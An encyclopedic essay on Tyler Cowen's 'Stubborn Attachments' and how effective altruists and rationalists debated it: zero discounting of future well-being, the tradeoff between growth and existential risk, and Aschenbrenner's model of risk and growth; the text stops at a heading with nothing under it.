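# Tyler Cowen's Stubborn Attachments in Effective Altruist and Rationalist Debate, 2018–2020

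## What the book argues, and why it does not discount future well-being

*Stubborn Attachments* is a short book of political philosophy by the American economist Tyler Cowen. Stripe Press published it on 16 October 2018, and Cowen told the podcast Economic Rockstar that he had been working on it for twenty years. He teaches at George Mason University, co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution and hosts the podcast Conversations with Tyler. He argues that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. By sustainable growth he means lasting growth in a measure of wealth that also counts leisure, household production and the environment. Much of his case rests on the claim that the well-being of people who will live centuries from now counts as much as the well-being of people alive today.

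Many effective altruists already believed that. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The movement overlaps with the rationalist community, the writers and readers of the site LessWrong and blogs such as Overcoming Bias, who care about reasoning well and about the long-run effects of technology. But many people in both groups thought that anyone concerned about the far future should first try to prevent human extinction, and only then (if at all) try to speed up growth.

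The longest exchange between the two sides is an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Robert Wiblin was director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on how to do good with a career, and both organisations released the recording. The economists Robin Hanson and Scott Sumner reviewed the book in November 2018, Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias and Sumner on EconLog, the blog of Econlib. In January 2019 Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, devoted a whole issue to the book. Its *About this Issue* introduces the respondents as an ethicist (Agnes Callard), a sociologist (Joshua Kim) and an entrepreneur (Eli Dourado).

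There was very little discussion of the book on the forums. Only one post under the EA Forum's *Tyler Cowen* tag dates from 2018–2020. Jørgen Ljønes wrote it in August 2020, and it drew three comments, but it discusses a 1992 paper Cowen co-wrote, not the book. A reading group on the book followed in August 2021. Users apply these tags by hand, so the list may be incomplete. LessWrong seems to have been no busier, and its long arguments with Cowen, which were about AI, came in 2023.

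### From compound growth to a rule

Cowen starts with an imaginary crop that the Chicago economist Frank Knight called the Crusonia plant, which grows larger every season from its own seeds. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces the name to *Robinson Crusoe*. Anyone who owned such a plant and did not heavily discount the future would value it enormously. Cowen argues that a modern, well-functioning economy is such a plant, because people have new ideas, most ideas do not disappear, and good institutions let later people build on them. Wiblin made the same point in statistical terms, noting that some national income series behave as if shocks never fade, in which case a small improvement today could still be making people richer hundreds of years from now.

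The argument relies heavily on compound growth. In his lead essay for Cato Unbound, Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. (One point a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3 over 120 years.) After 55.5 years, a country that adds two points to its growth rate will have three times the income it would otherwise have had, because 1.02 raised to the power 55.5 is 3. The same tripling takes 110.4 years with one extra point and 22.5 years with five, according to Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, a law review article that sets out much of the later book. He stresses that these horizons are decades or about a century, not millions of years.

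Cowen focuses on a tripling because he does not trust fine comparisons of welfare. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have long doubted that anyone can say whether the overall result is an improvement. The best-known reason is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no procedure meeting a few reasonable conditions will always turn individual rankings into one consistent social ranking. Cowen therefore looks for cases where one outcome is so much better that this problem hardly matters. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930, and he thinks virtually everyone would agree. Given time, growth produces differences this clear, and does so on most sets of values, since a richer society has longer lives and less pain but also more art, travel, discovery and (he believes) kinder workplaces. Cowen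 calls himself a pluralist, meaning that he thinks several such goods matter in their own right and not just as sources of happiness.

There are two decent objections to this step. A Cato Institute review points out that Cowen's broad measure of income, Wealth Plus, assumes that everyone would agree on what goes into it, which Arrow's theorem seems to rule out. That is a problem for close calls, such as how much leisure is worth a point of output, but much less of one for Denmark. The blogger Zach Freitas-Groff criticized the measure itself in *Be Careful About a Stubborn Attachment to Growth* (2018). If a policy led to one fewer private jet a year, worth $50 million, and $30 million more housing, measured growth would fall. Yet many people would say that society's resources had increased, since the dollars come from very different buyers. Adding leisure and clean air to GDP does not solve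 this problem, because prices already depend on who has the money.

The next premise is that future well-being counts in full, so a small but lasting rise in the growth rate outweighs nearly any one-time loss in the present. This leads Cowen to what the 2007 article calls the Principle of Growth, which is that political choices should maximise the rate of sustainable growth. He wants people to follow it as a rule rather than reconsider it case by case, because each departure deprives later generations of a great deal. He offers it as a practical guide, not as a contender for the best ethical theory. The principle does not recommend fast growth that cannot last. Cowen's example is the Shah of Iran, whose forced modernisation brought high growth for a while and then a revolution.

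Cowen argues that rights limit what may be done for the sake of growth, and he calls them "nearly absolute". He rejects, for example, killing a baby to gain $5 billion of GDP. He told Wiblin that his grounds are intuitive, that some acts are too horrible, and that rights serve in the book as a kind of placeholder. He leaves open which rights people have.

Any theory that judges acts by their distant consequences must also deal with effects that nobody can foresee. Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of people's days, which affects which children they conceive and perhaps whether some future Hitler is born. Cowen replies that this uncertainty swamps small benefits but not very large ones, and that a much richer future has a high enough expected value to stand above what he calls the "froth". The uncertainty also supports his case for rights, because if nobody can know the long-run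 effects of killing the baby, the supposed gain from doing so gives no firm reason to break the rule.

### Discounting money and discounting well-being

Cowen accepts most of the discounting that economists routinely do. A dollar invested today can become more than a dollar next year, so a dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar now. But well-being cannot be invested to earn interest, so this reason for discounting does not apply to it.

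The standard formula keeps the two ideas apart. Economists write the discount rate on consumption as

r = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the amount by which later well-being counts for less just because it is later. Cowen's claim is that δ should be about zero between generations. The other term can stay positive. With δ = 0, η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the rate on consumption is 2% even though every person counts equally. So it is no contradiction that 91% of philosophers and 77% of economists, in a survey of experts described in *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), were comfortable with a social discount rate of 2%. That figure is evidence about r, and says nothing directly about δ.

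Cowen's 2007 article includes a table of how many future benefits equal a single present one when δ is not zero. Part of it is below.

| Years ahead | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 13,780.6 |
| 500 | 144.7 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |

If lives are discounted at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 39 billion lives five centuries from now. The oddity also arises between two future dates, since at the same rate one death 200 years from now equals 131.5 deaths 300 years from now.

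In the interview, Cowen said that applying a discount rate of 5% or 7% to the whole of society can make five cents today worth more than the existence of the entire world hundreds of years from now. At 7% for 500 years, five cents grows to 0.05 × 1.07⁵⁰⁰, or about 25 trillion dollars. That is less than the 80 trillion dollars or more that the world economy produced in 2018 alone, but another century at 7% multiplies the figure by nearly 870. Any positive rate, however low, eventually produces the same result.

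Cowen's other example uses Einstein's theory of relativity, under which astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light age only slightly as thousands or millions of years pass on Earth. Suppose a crew will return in the very distant future. Mission control surely shouldn't save on the fuel for a safe landing just because the landing is so far off. And if these astronauts' lives keep their full value, Cowen asks, how do they differ from everyone else who will be alive then?

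I think most readers will answer that the astronauts are alive now and that somebody sent them.

Mission control has obligations to its crew that it may not have to strangers. The example counts against caring less about people's well-being because of the date when it occurs, but it does not rule out other reasons for caring less.

Cowen had been making this case since at least 1992, when he and the philosopher Derek Parfit published a joint paper, "Against the Social Discount Rate". Parfit had already argued against the rate in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one passage of the paper, Cowen and Parfit ask readers to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Much of the paper examines the reasons people give for discounting. Cowen and Parfit answer several of them by saying that the reason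 may be good but concerns something other than time, such as risk or kinship, which people should count directly. Cowen describes *Stubborn Attachments* as an attempt to work out the implications of Parfit's appendix, since the appendix does not discuss economic growth.

### How well the premise holds up

In the Cato Unbound exchange, Callard says flatly that Cowen does not refute discounting. She reads the astronaut example as half a joke and takes his real argument to be an analogy: if distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time shouldn't either. Her description seems right, and it means the argument will persuade only people who already accept the claim about space.

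Hanson (2018), in a review also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, observes that most people act as though they care little about the distant future, and that perfectly consistent preferences, including moral ones, can represent that attitude. Cowen answered the review on Twitter but did not address this point. The nearest thing to a reply is in his 2007 article, where he argues that impatience may explain why a person wants a steak dinner now, but unborn great-great-grandchildren are not sitting around waiting, and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us. This argument rules out impatience as a justification for caring less about the distant future, but it does not answer someone who just cares less and offers no justification. Cowen believes that some things are objectively good, so he can call such a person consistent but mistaken, though he is then relying on the reader's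 reaction to cases like the nickel.

In his Cato Unbound essay, Cowen says that the discount rate need not be exactly zero in all circumstances, so long as the chance of a much better future has decisive weight. Someone might give everybody born after 2200 a hundredth of the weight of a person alive today. That person avoids the nickel problem, because the weight stops falling, and still has strong reason to favour growth if enough people will live after 2200. Cowen only needs concern for future people not to shrink to nothing, which is much easier to defend than strict equality.

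Cowen thinks a compromise popular among economists still discounts the distant future too heavily. When the right discount rate is unknown, they average the present values that the candidate rates produce. The lower rates increasingly determine that average over time, because the higher ones shrink distant values to almost nothing. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, a dollar due in a century is worth about 19 cents today, which implies a rate of under 2% rather than the 3% given by averaging the rates themselves. Cowen accepts this reasoning for most practical purposes, but he objects that the rate stays above zero, so over a long enough horizon one life today still outweighs the survival of the world.

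Hanson accepts the book's main claims and is more annoyed by what Cowen leaves out. If future people matter so much, he asks, would Cowen end taxes on bequests, give politicians twenty-year terms, and let people bind themselves and their children to lifelong commitments? Cowen replied that he had already publicly endorsed much of the list, that presidents for life were a bad idea, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies. Cowen also argues that interest rates give too little weight to future people, who cannot bid in today's markets. Hanson thinks this is like saying that car firms neglect customers they have not consulted one by one. He argues that long-lived funds could make deals with future people, and could lower interest rates by reinvesting their returns, if the law did not prevent it. But this argument is about why rates are high, and doesn't change how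 much later lives matter morally.

Ljønes's post returns to the argument from kinship. People commonly think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and more to their grandchildren than to remote descendants. Cowen and Parfit reply that this supports a discount for degrees of kinship, which must level off somewhere because even strangers have some claim on us. They add that the discount applies to benefits and not harms: a government may favour its own citizens in handing out benefits, but may not move nuclear tests from Nevada to the South Pacific to spare them the radiation. Ljønes sees no support for that asymmetry, and thinks someone who believes in special obligations to their own group might well apply them to harms too. He may be right, but this does little to weaken Cowen's argument. Kinship becomes negligible after a few generations, so it gives no reason to count the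 people of 2500 for less than the people of 2300, and does not support anything like a ratio of 39 billion to one.

The post's other complaint concerns double counting, the worry that a zero discount rate favours descendants twice if people today already make sacrifices for them. Cowen and Parfit reply that when a man's best friend is rescued, the friend's life and the man's own joy are both real benefits. Ljønes finds the comparison weak because neither benefit comes at the other's expense. He instead imagines that you give your brother an apple, then the two of you find another and split it, leaving him with one and a half and you with half. For this to justify discounting, the present generation would have to be a net giver, the discount would have to return some of the gift, and future people would have to remain at least as well off as we are. Ljønes doubts that all three conditions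 hold, and he remains largely convinced that discount rates as high as those most countries use are immoral.

Sumner raises a more serious objection, while granting Cowen a zero discount rate on well-being. He writes that Cowen in a few places moves from not discounting future utility to not discounting future consumption. If the people of 2218 are rich, losing a little consumption will barely affect their well-being. Sumner would not be surprised if, once people have the necessities, each doubling of income raised utility by only one or two per cent. On that guess, Cowen's tripled income, which is about 1.6 doublings, adds about 1.6 to 3.2 per cent to well-being. Kim similarly asks why today's wealth should not be spread more evenly, since his grandchildren will be much richer than he is anyway.

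Cowen dealt with part of this in a 2007 footnote, where he argued that if an extra dollar does less for the rich, it should count for less because they are rich, not because of the date. That keeps the discount rate on well-being at zero. But large future gains in income still translate into smaller gains in well-being, because each further gain is worth less the richer people become. A gain of 2 or 3 per cent for everybody, every year, for centuries, may still outweigh a single sacrifice now, and Econlib's reviewer ends up close to Cowen on policy, partly because the same scepticism shrinks the benefits of redistribution. But the arithmetic alone no longer makes the case for growth overwhelming. Cowen more or less concedes this in his Cato essay, where he says that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth, while the pluralist's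 reasons are compelling. Much of his case therefore depends on his pluralism, and a reader who cares only about happiness can accept zero discounting and be much less enthusiastic about growth.

Wiblin did not dispute any of this. He said that he knew of almost no moral philosophers who favour discounting welfare purely because it is in the future, and wondered whether society's doing so was among its biggest moral mistakes. Cowen said that he found it fairly easy to convince philosophers of a zero discount rate, but hard to get them to accept that growth might then matter more than redistribution. He found that economists were already keen on growth but resisted a zero rate. Wiblin objected to neither idea, and about halfway through their discussion of the book he turned to where they differed. He asked why, if the long run matters this much, people should work on raising the rate of growth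 rather than on making sure that it never falls to zero.

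## Growth or survival: how the answer depends on how long civilisation lasts

The objection behind Wiblin's question is that a longtermist who has to choose between growth and survival should put survival first. If people in the distant future count as much as people today, then nearly everything of value lies ahead, and extinction would destroy all of it. Slower growth only makes people wait longer to become rich.

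The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent case for speed. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. On these figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technological progress, or anything that leads to it, such as economic growth.

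Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should follow the rule "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring their settlement forward by years or decades at most, so even a small change in the chance of ever settling them matters far more than when it happens. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

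The argument also works for people who value friendship, art or achievement as well as happiness, provided that extra lives keep adding value and later ones keep most of their weight. Bostrom allows one important exception, for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway, and who see no loss in lives that never begin. For them, extinction in 2003 would have taken about forty years of life from each of six billion people, which is terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease. They might also favour faster technological progress, in the hope that new medicine would keep them alive long enough to enjoy its other benefits. Cowen cannot use this exception, because he agreed with Wiblin that he simply adds up the consequences for everyone, within the limits of rights.

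### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that well-being rises for a while and then levels off, and that faster progress only brings the final level one year nearer. This gain is worth at most one year at the final level, however long civilisation lasts. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of the future. If civilisation would otherwise last 100 years, that is one year, and the two gains are about equal. If it would last 700 years, the cut in risk is worth seven years. If it would last a billion, the cut is worth ten million years, which is roughly Bostrom's figure.

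The comparison changes if growth never levels off. Suppose well-being itself grows by 2% a year until civilisation ends. A society that is one year ahead is 2% better off in every later year, so the head start is worth 2% of the whole future, twice as much as reducing the risk by one percentage point. The time horizon no longer matters, because a longer future increases both gains in the same proportion.

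In a middle case, well-being starts near zero and rises by the same amount each year. This is roughly what happens if income grows steadily and each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The table gives the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would be worth as much as one year of faster progress.

| Path of well-being | 100 years | 700 years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
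| Levels off | 1 | 0.14 | 0.0000001 |
| Rises by a fixed amount each year | 2 | 0.29 | 0.0000002 |
| Grows by 2% a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wiblin asked Cowen whether welfare would eventually reach a plateau, and Cowen said the world would end first. But his other forecasts in the Conversations with Tyler interview look much like a plateau. He thought technology might make human life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better, and that population would stabilise and then decline slightly. Growth of 2% a year for 700 years would multiply well-being about a million times. Cowen could say that art, discovery and the other goods he values will keep growing with wealth, but it is hard to see them growing a millionfold.

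The comparison also depends on how much effort each gain takes. A country that grows at 2.1% a year instead of 2% is one year ahead after about 20 years, and seven years ahead after about 140. Suppose the same effort could either gain one year of progress or cut extinction risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. Assuming well-being levels off, the cut would be worth less than a month if civilisation lasts 700 years, and 100,000 years if it lasts a billion.

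Cowen made a similar point about nuclear war. Wiblin said he would almost always advise people to work on preventing it rather than on growth, because far fewer people do. Cowen also recommended the work and called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue", but he did not know what most people could do about them, whereas most people can do plenty to raise growth. That is a good reason for someone with no special access to choose growth, but a much weaker one for a president or for a foundation that can pay people to look for better ideas. Cowen said he would be keen to support such work through his own grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

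### Neither too short nor too long

In 2007 Cowen worried only that the time horizon might be too short. If the world were ending tomorrow, he wrote, there would be little point in maximising growth and we might as well throw a party. An extra percentage point of annual growth takes 161 years to make income five times what it would otherwise have been, so the case for growth gets stronger the longer civilisation has left.

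Cowen later added an upper limit to the time horizon for his argument. On 5 November 2019 he spoke about the book at Stanford, in a lecture listed as the Mercatus Center's *Is Economic Growth a Moral Imperative?* In *The Great Reset* (2020), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a Stanford lecture on time horizons, evidently this one. Cowen remembered very little of it, but thought he had said that his argument requires a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. If civilisation could last for an extremely long time, "you just care about safety". According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a later seminar, he listed this among the known problems with the book and said his approach works best for people who expect civilisation to last for a more modest time.

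In this reply, Cowen accepts that Bostrom's conclusion follows from Bostrom's time horizon, but he disputes the horizon. So it matters how long Cowen thinks civilisation will last, and he has given several answers.

Wiblin asked for the chance that neither humans nor any successor species would exist in a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand years. Cowen called the chance "extremely small" for a hundred years. For a thousand, he instead gave at least a 10% chance of a collapse into a much poorer and more violent world, like that of the *Mad Max* films, with some people still alive. Later he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the most likely outcome was an end in 10,000 years, and said that was still long enough for higher growth now to help billions of people. His shortest estimate comes from the Stanford lecture, where he gave humanity another "700 or 800 years". He told Patel that this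 was half joking and half serious, and that he remembered the number only because he had seen it quoted on Twitter.

These statements are easier to compare as hazard rates, meaning the chance that civilisation ends in a given year. If that chance is the same every year, civilisation's average lifespan in years is one divided by it. The table below treats 10,000 years and 750 years as such averages.

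| Cowen's statement | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% within 1,000 years | at least 0.0105% | at least 1% | at least 10% |
| An end in 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| "700 or 800 years" | 0.13% | 12% | 74% |

The two figures from 2018 agree almost exactly. The Stanford figure implies a hazard rate about thirteen times as high, and with it a 12% chance that civilisation ends within a century, which is too high to call "extremely small". Part of the gap may come from confusing extinction with collapse. Cowen also told Wiblin that he expected the risk of extinction to rise over the next century. A rate that is low now and higher later would fit both a safe first century and an end after 700 or 800 years. But it would still put the chance of an end within 1,000 years at around 75%, and "at least 10 percent" would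 be an odd description of that.

If civilisation lasts 750 years and well-being levels off, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth seven or eight years of progress. With the horizon of nearly 10,000 years that Cowen's 2018 answers imply, it is worth almost a century. If people could rebuild after a *Mad Max* collapse, the future would be longer still. All of these were offhand guesses, and Cowen called the one that most helps his case half joking.

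Bostrom's side also has a difficulty here. If the hazard rate never changes, removing all risk for one year adds only one year to the expected future, whatever the rate is, because the danger returns the next year. Wiblin made a similar point when he said that at a risk of 1% a year, getting through this year is not worth so much, since we would probably destroy ourselves later, though a risk that large should also be easier to reduce. Cowen agreed. A cut in risk now adds millions of expected years only if a long period of very low risk follows. But even on Cowen's numbers, a permanent cut is worth much more than a temporary one, because halving the hazard rate for good turns 750 expected years into 1,500. Cowen tends to treat the horizon as a fact that people must plan around, but it partly depends on what they do.

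### Why Cowen expects an end, and doubts that space will prevent it

Cowen's main reason for expecting civilisation to end is war. He told Patel that a major war is unlikely in any single year but certain over a long enough period. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has declined over the long run. Cowen thinks the same data fit a pattern in which major wars come less often but each is worse than the last. He also expects weapons to become cheaper and easier to carry, since technology that gives people more command over energy also gives them more power to destroy. He asked Patel what would happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000.

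Patel replied that free societies innovate faster than their enemies and so can stay ahead of them, an argument he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch. Cowen answered that destroying things takes far fewer resources than building them. He was also less worried about a powerful tyranny than about a "wacky general", an insane president or a false alarm about incoming missiles.

Cowen himself raised some evidence on the other side. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected a wave of simple terrorist attacks, but it did not come. Few people seem to have the skill, motive and organisation to do even as much damage as existing weapons allow, and Cowen said this made him a little more optimistic. A disaster that could happen in any year may also never happen if the risk falls fast enough. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, civilisation would have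 about an 82% chance of never ending this way. Cowen's pessimism therefore depends on the danger staying roughly level or rising.

Settling other planets might reduce the danger, since a single war could not then reach everyone. Cowen doubted that people would spread far into space, and expected our corner of the galaxy to be "wiped out before we get that far". He told Wiblin that space is too distant, travel puts severe strain on the body, messages are limited by the speed of light, and settlers would have to build their own atmosphere. He also saw little economic reason to go while the oceans and deserts had so much room left. He still accepted that settlements on the Moon or Mars could protect humanity against a big nuclear war, and said that as a legislator he would vote for more spending on space.

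Wiblin agreed that humans would not travel to other galaxies, but suggested that self-replicating probes carrying some form of machine intelligence might. Cowen replied that we see no such probes from anywhere else. This is a form of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. One possible explanation is that civilisations usually die before they spread. Wiblin pointed to another, that life may have begun only once, by chance, in which case the absence of other civilisations is not evidence about our own prospects. Cowen granted that the paradox was weaker than people used to think, but still counted it as some evidence for pessimism. That seems fair, but it is not enough evidence to move from "unlikely" to "practically impossible".

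### Small chances of a vast future

Cowen's argument may fail even if a very long future is unlikely. Wiblin asked whether people should concentrate on the case where humanity leaves the galaxy, even if it probably never will, because almost all the matter and energy that could support life is outside it. A one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years adds 1,000 years to the expected future, which is more than Cowen's entire estimate of 700 or 800 years. Anyone who maximises expected value will therefore end up with something like Bostrom's priorities, unless the chance of a vast future is extremely small.

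Cowen answered, most clearly to Patel, that this is a kind of Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Most people suspect that a remote chance of an enormous prize shouldn't settle every decision, although they disagree about why. Cowen said that if we reason this way about space, nothing about the world we live in matters much any more. "If that's right, it's right", he added, but his intuition was that such arguments should not apply here and that we need something that works for humans on Earth.

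How good this answer is depends on the probability. One chance in a billion might deserve to be ignored, but people insure against risks well below 1%, and nobody considers that Pascal's mistake. Cowen told Patel that the difficulties of space travel are "really binding constraints" and told Wiblin that he would bet against galactic settlement, but he never said at what odds.

Cowen also applied the charge to his own argument. Near the end of their discussion of the book, Wiblin defended the case for growth, saying it seemed robust because even a 10% chance of a big and glorious future should loom very large. Cowen agreed, then asked what would follow if the chance of sustained growth were only 1%. In that case, he said, he might be offering "the new version of Pascal's Wager", preaching faith in a distant future in the hope that belief would help bring it about. Hanson made much the same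 complaint two months later, noting that Cowen relies on only a finite chance of eternal growth and arguing that a policy built around such an unlikely outcome will almost certainly look like a huge mistake later.

Cowen could have defended growth better by pointing to its benefits within a lifetime. An extra two percentage points of growth a year triples income in that time, and he thinks humanity is very likely to survive the next hundred years. His case for growth relies on an unlikely outcome only when he makes it depend on an endless future. But this defence supports reducing the risk of nuclear war equally well, because that would also benefit people who are already alive.

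Cowen's fullest statement about risk came in reply to Eli Dourado, who asked how much growth we should give up for greater safety. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), Cowen wrote that he does not believe in maximising the expected value of civilisation and would place special weight on the harm of extinction. He would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the current galaxy and a 49% chance of destroying it, even though its expected value is 1.02 galaxies. Someone who accepted ten such bets in a row would have about a 0.12% chance of having anything left.

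Refusing the bet is consistent with Cowen's dislike of Pascal's wager, because in both cases he will not let a huge possible gain outweigh everything else. But it does not help him put growth ahead of safety. Someone who gives extinction extra weight should be willing to sacrifice more growth to avoid it than someone who maximises expected value over the same horizon. Cowen admitted that the book offers no solution when growth and safety conflict, but he thought such conflicts were uncommon because better institutions usually improve both.

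## Whether economic growth raises or lowers existential risk

Cowen had already told Wiblin much the same thing in the Conversations with Tyler interview. If he is right, a longtermist rarely has to choose between growth and safety. Early drafts of the book contained far more about existential risk. He never repudiated that material, but he cut it over several years as other people published on the subject, because he thought growth was more underrated.

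### Cowen's case and Wiblin's doubts

Cowen's simplest example is national defence. Somebody will eventually conquer a society that stays poor, and the conquerors will probably be nasty. Other societies have collapsed because they could not cope with drought or failed harvests. When Wiblin asked whether this still applies, Cowen said that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would collapse, fall to an invader or stop being free. Even slow growth would do damage, because a government deep in debt cuts back on things like the science that might stop an asteroid.

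Wiblin agreed that an end to American growth would be very bad. But he thought this was an argument for enough growth, and he doubted that going from 4% a year to 8% would make anyone safer. Cowen answered that the United States was growing only 2.7% a year during a boom, so it was far from growing too fast. That is a reasonable reply about America in 2018, though it implies that some rate would be too fast.

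They disagreed more sharply about whether people are wise enough for the technology they already have. Wiblin quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology, and worried that growth mostly adds to the technology. Cowen thought that institutions were improving faster. He guessed that new technology accounted for about one percentage point of the previous year's roughly 4.8% growth in the world economy, and that most of the rest came from better management and institutions.

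These figures are not much of an answer to Wiblin. Much of the growth Cowen had in mind came from Chinese and Indian companies learning to use existing technology well, which is little evidence about whether governments are getting better at controlling weapons. Dangerous technology also reaches more people through this kind of learning.

Wiblin's best example was the Soviet Union, whose economy grew very fast under Stalin. That growth helped it build nuclear weapons and so enter a standoff that might have destroyed everyone. Cowen called it one of the clearest cases of growth doing good, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. Wiblin replied that this looks good in hindsight, but that in 1949 a person might well have wished for a world with only one nuclear power. Cowen pointed out that the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war came when just one country had them. He may be right that Soviet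 growth was good on balance, but the example still weakens his argument that growth pays for a country's defences, because growth also pays for its rivals' weapons.

Cowen also doubted that anyone could stop growth safely. Suppose we knew that the world would survive only if people lived like Tolkien's hobbits. Getting there would take brutal totalitarian government, he said, and the attempt might bring on the nuclear war sooner. He compared it to slamming on the brakes of a car that then careens off a cliff, and said he would rather improve warning systems and make nuclear weapons safer. This is a good argument against forcing the whole world to stop, but it does not show that 3% growth is safer than 2%, or that governments cannot hold back a single dangerous technology. (Cowen had little faith in that either. If one country banned a form of genetic engineering, he expected parents to go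 to another.)

Wiblin thought that even if growth makes the world safer, it is an odd thing for someone worried about safety to work on. Wages and profits already reward people for raising growth, and there is much less money in preventing a war. Cowen said the choice depended on a person's talents, and that too many people had become complacent and did just well enough to get by. That may be true, but it only shows that the world has too little growth, and doesn't answer Wiblin's point that work on safety is even more neglected.

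### Dourado asks for a number

In *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself?*, published at Cato Unbound, Eli Dourado (2019) asked Cowen how much risk is acceptable. He imagined an action with a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. On average it would make the world 50% richer, but he expected Cowen to reject it. Yet a society that refused every gamble with some chance of disaster could hardly grow. Dourado suggested two solutions. Society could refuse gambles that might end civilisation and maximise the average result in all others, or it could build some degree of caution into the measure of wealth itself. If Cowen preferred the second, Dourado asked how he would choose the degree.

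Cowen's reply gave special weight to extinction but offered neither a figure nor a general solution. His view that growth and safety seldom conflict is hard to reconcile with Dourado's list of ways to raise growth, in the same exchange, which included looser safety standards for emerging technologies. Dourado argued that we would probably have no planes, trains or cars if people had insisted on today's standards from the start. Growth and safety can conflict over such standards, and people have to decide on them one technology at a time.

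### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, tried to answer the question with a mathematical model. He was at Columbia University and had been a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he posted the draft on the EA Forum that September. The draft does not cite Cowen and builds on earlier economic work about growth, pollution and the value of life.

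The model economy has two sectors. One makes ordinary consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, which include anything from pollution control to laboratory protection and nuclear treaties. People can work in either sector, or do research that makes one of them more productive. The hazard rate is

δ = k · Cᵋ / Hᵝ

where δ is the hazard rate (and not, as in the discounting formula, pure time preference), C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption grows by 1%, and β is the percentage by which it falls when safety output grows by 1%.

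If both sectors double in size, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, it rises by about 7%. So an economy that keeps spending the same share on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows.

But people may not keep spending the same share on safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption means less to them, so staying alive matters more by comparison. How much more depends on γ (written η in the discounting formula), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Once people are fairly well off, doubling their consumption raises the value they put on survival, relative to that consumption, by about 41% if γ is 1.5 and by 100% if γ is 2. Workers and scientists then move into safety. For a while the growing economy still pushes the hazard up, but eventually safety grows fast enough to bring it down. Economists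 call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one as countries develop.

The people in this model discount the future at 2% a year, so the result does not depend on Cowen's zero discount rate. With γ at 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises their concern about safety roughly as much as halving their discount rate would.

In his main simulation, Aschenbrenner set today's existential risk at about 0.1% a year and found a 19.3% chance that humanity never destroys itself. He then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for thirty years, which speeds up the whole economy in this model, and the chance rose to 20.8%. Risk went up at first and stayed higher for centuries, but the dangerous period ended sooner. A temporary boom that left society no richer in the end cut the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, which fits Cowen's insistence on growth that lasts.

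The result holds only under the conditions in the table. "Best spending" means the split between consumption and safety that an impatient public would choose if it could coordinate perfectly.

| | ε below β | ε somewhat above β | ε far above β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share spent on safety | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard grows without limit |
| Best spending, γ at most 1 | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard settles above zero, so catastrophe is certain eventually | Catastrophe is certain |
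| Best spending, γ above 1 | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard rises, then falls to zero | Catastrophe is certain |

Aschenbrenner thought the middle column the most likely, because risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably grown too. He had no good data on that spending. The right-hand column applies when (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of research productivity, which earlier work puts between 0.5 and 2. If β is 0.3, catastrophe becomes certain once ε passes a point between 0.45 and 0.9. The simulation sets ε at 0.4, slightly below that range, and Aschenbrenner called the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". He set it aside because nothing people do in that case changes the outcome.

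### Dangerous years and dangerous inventions

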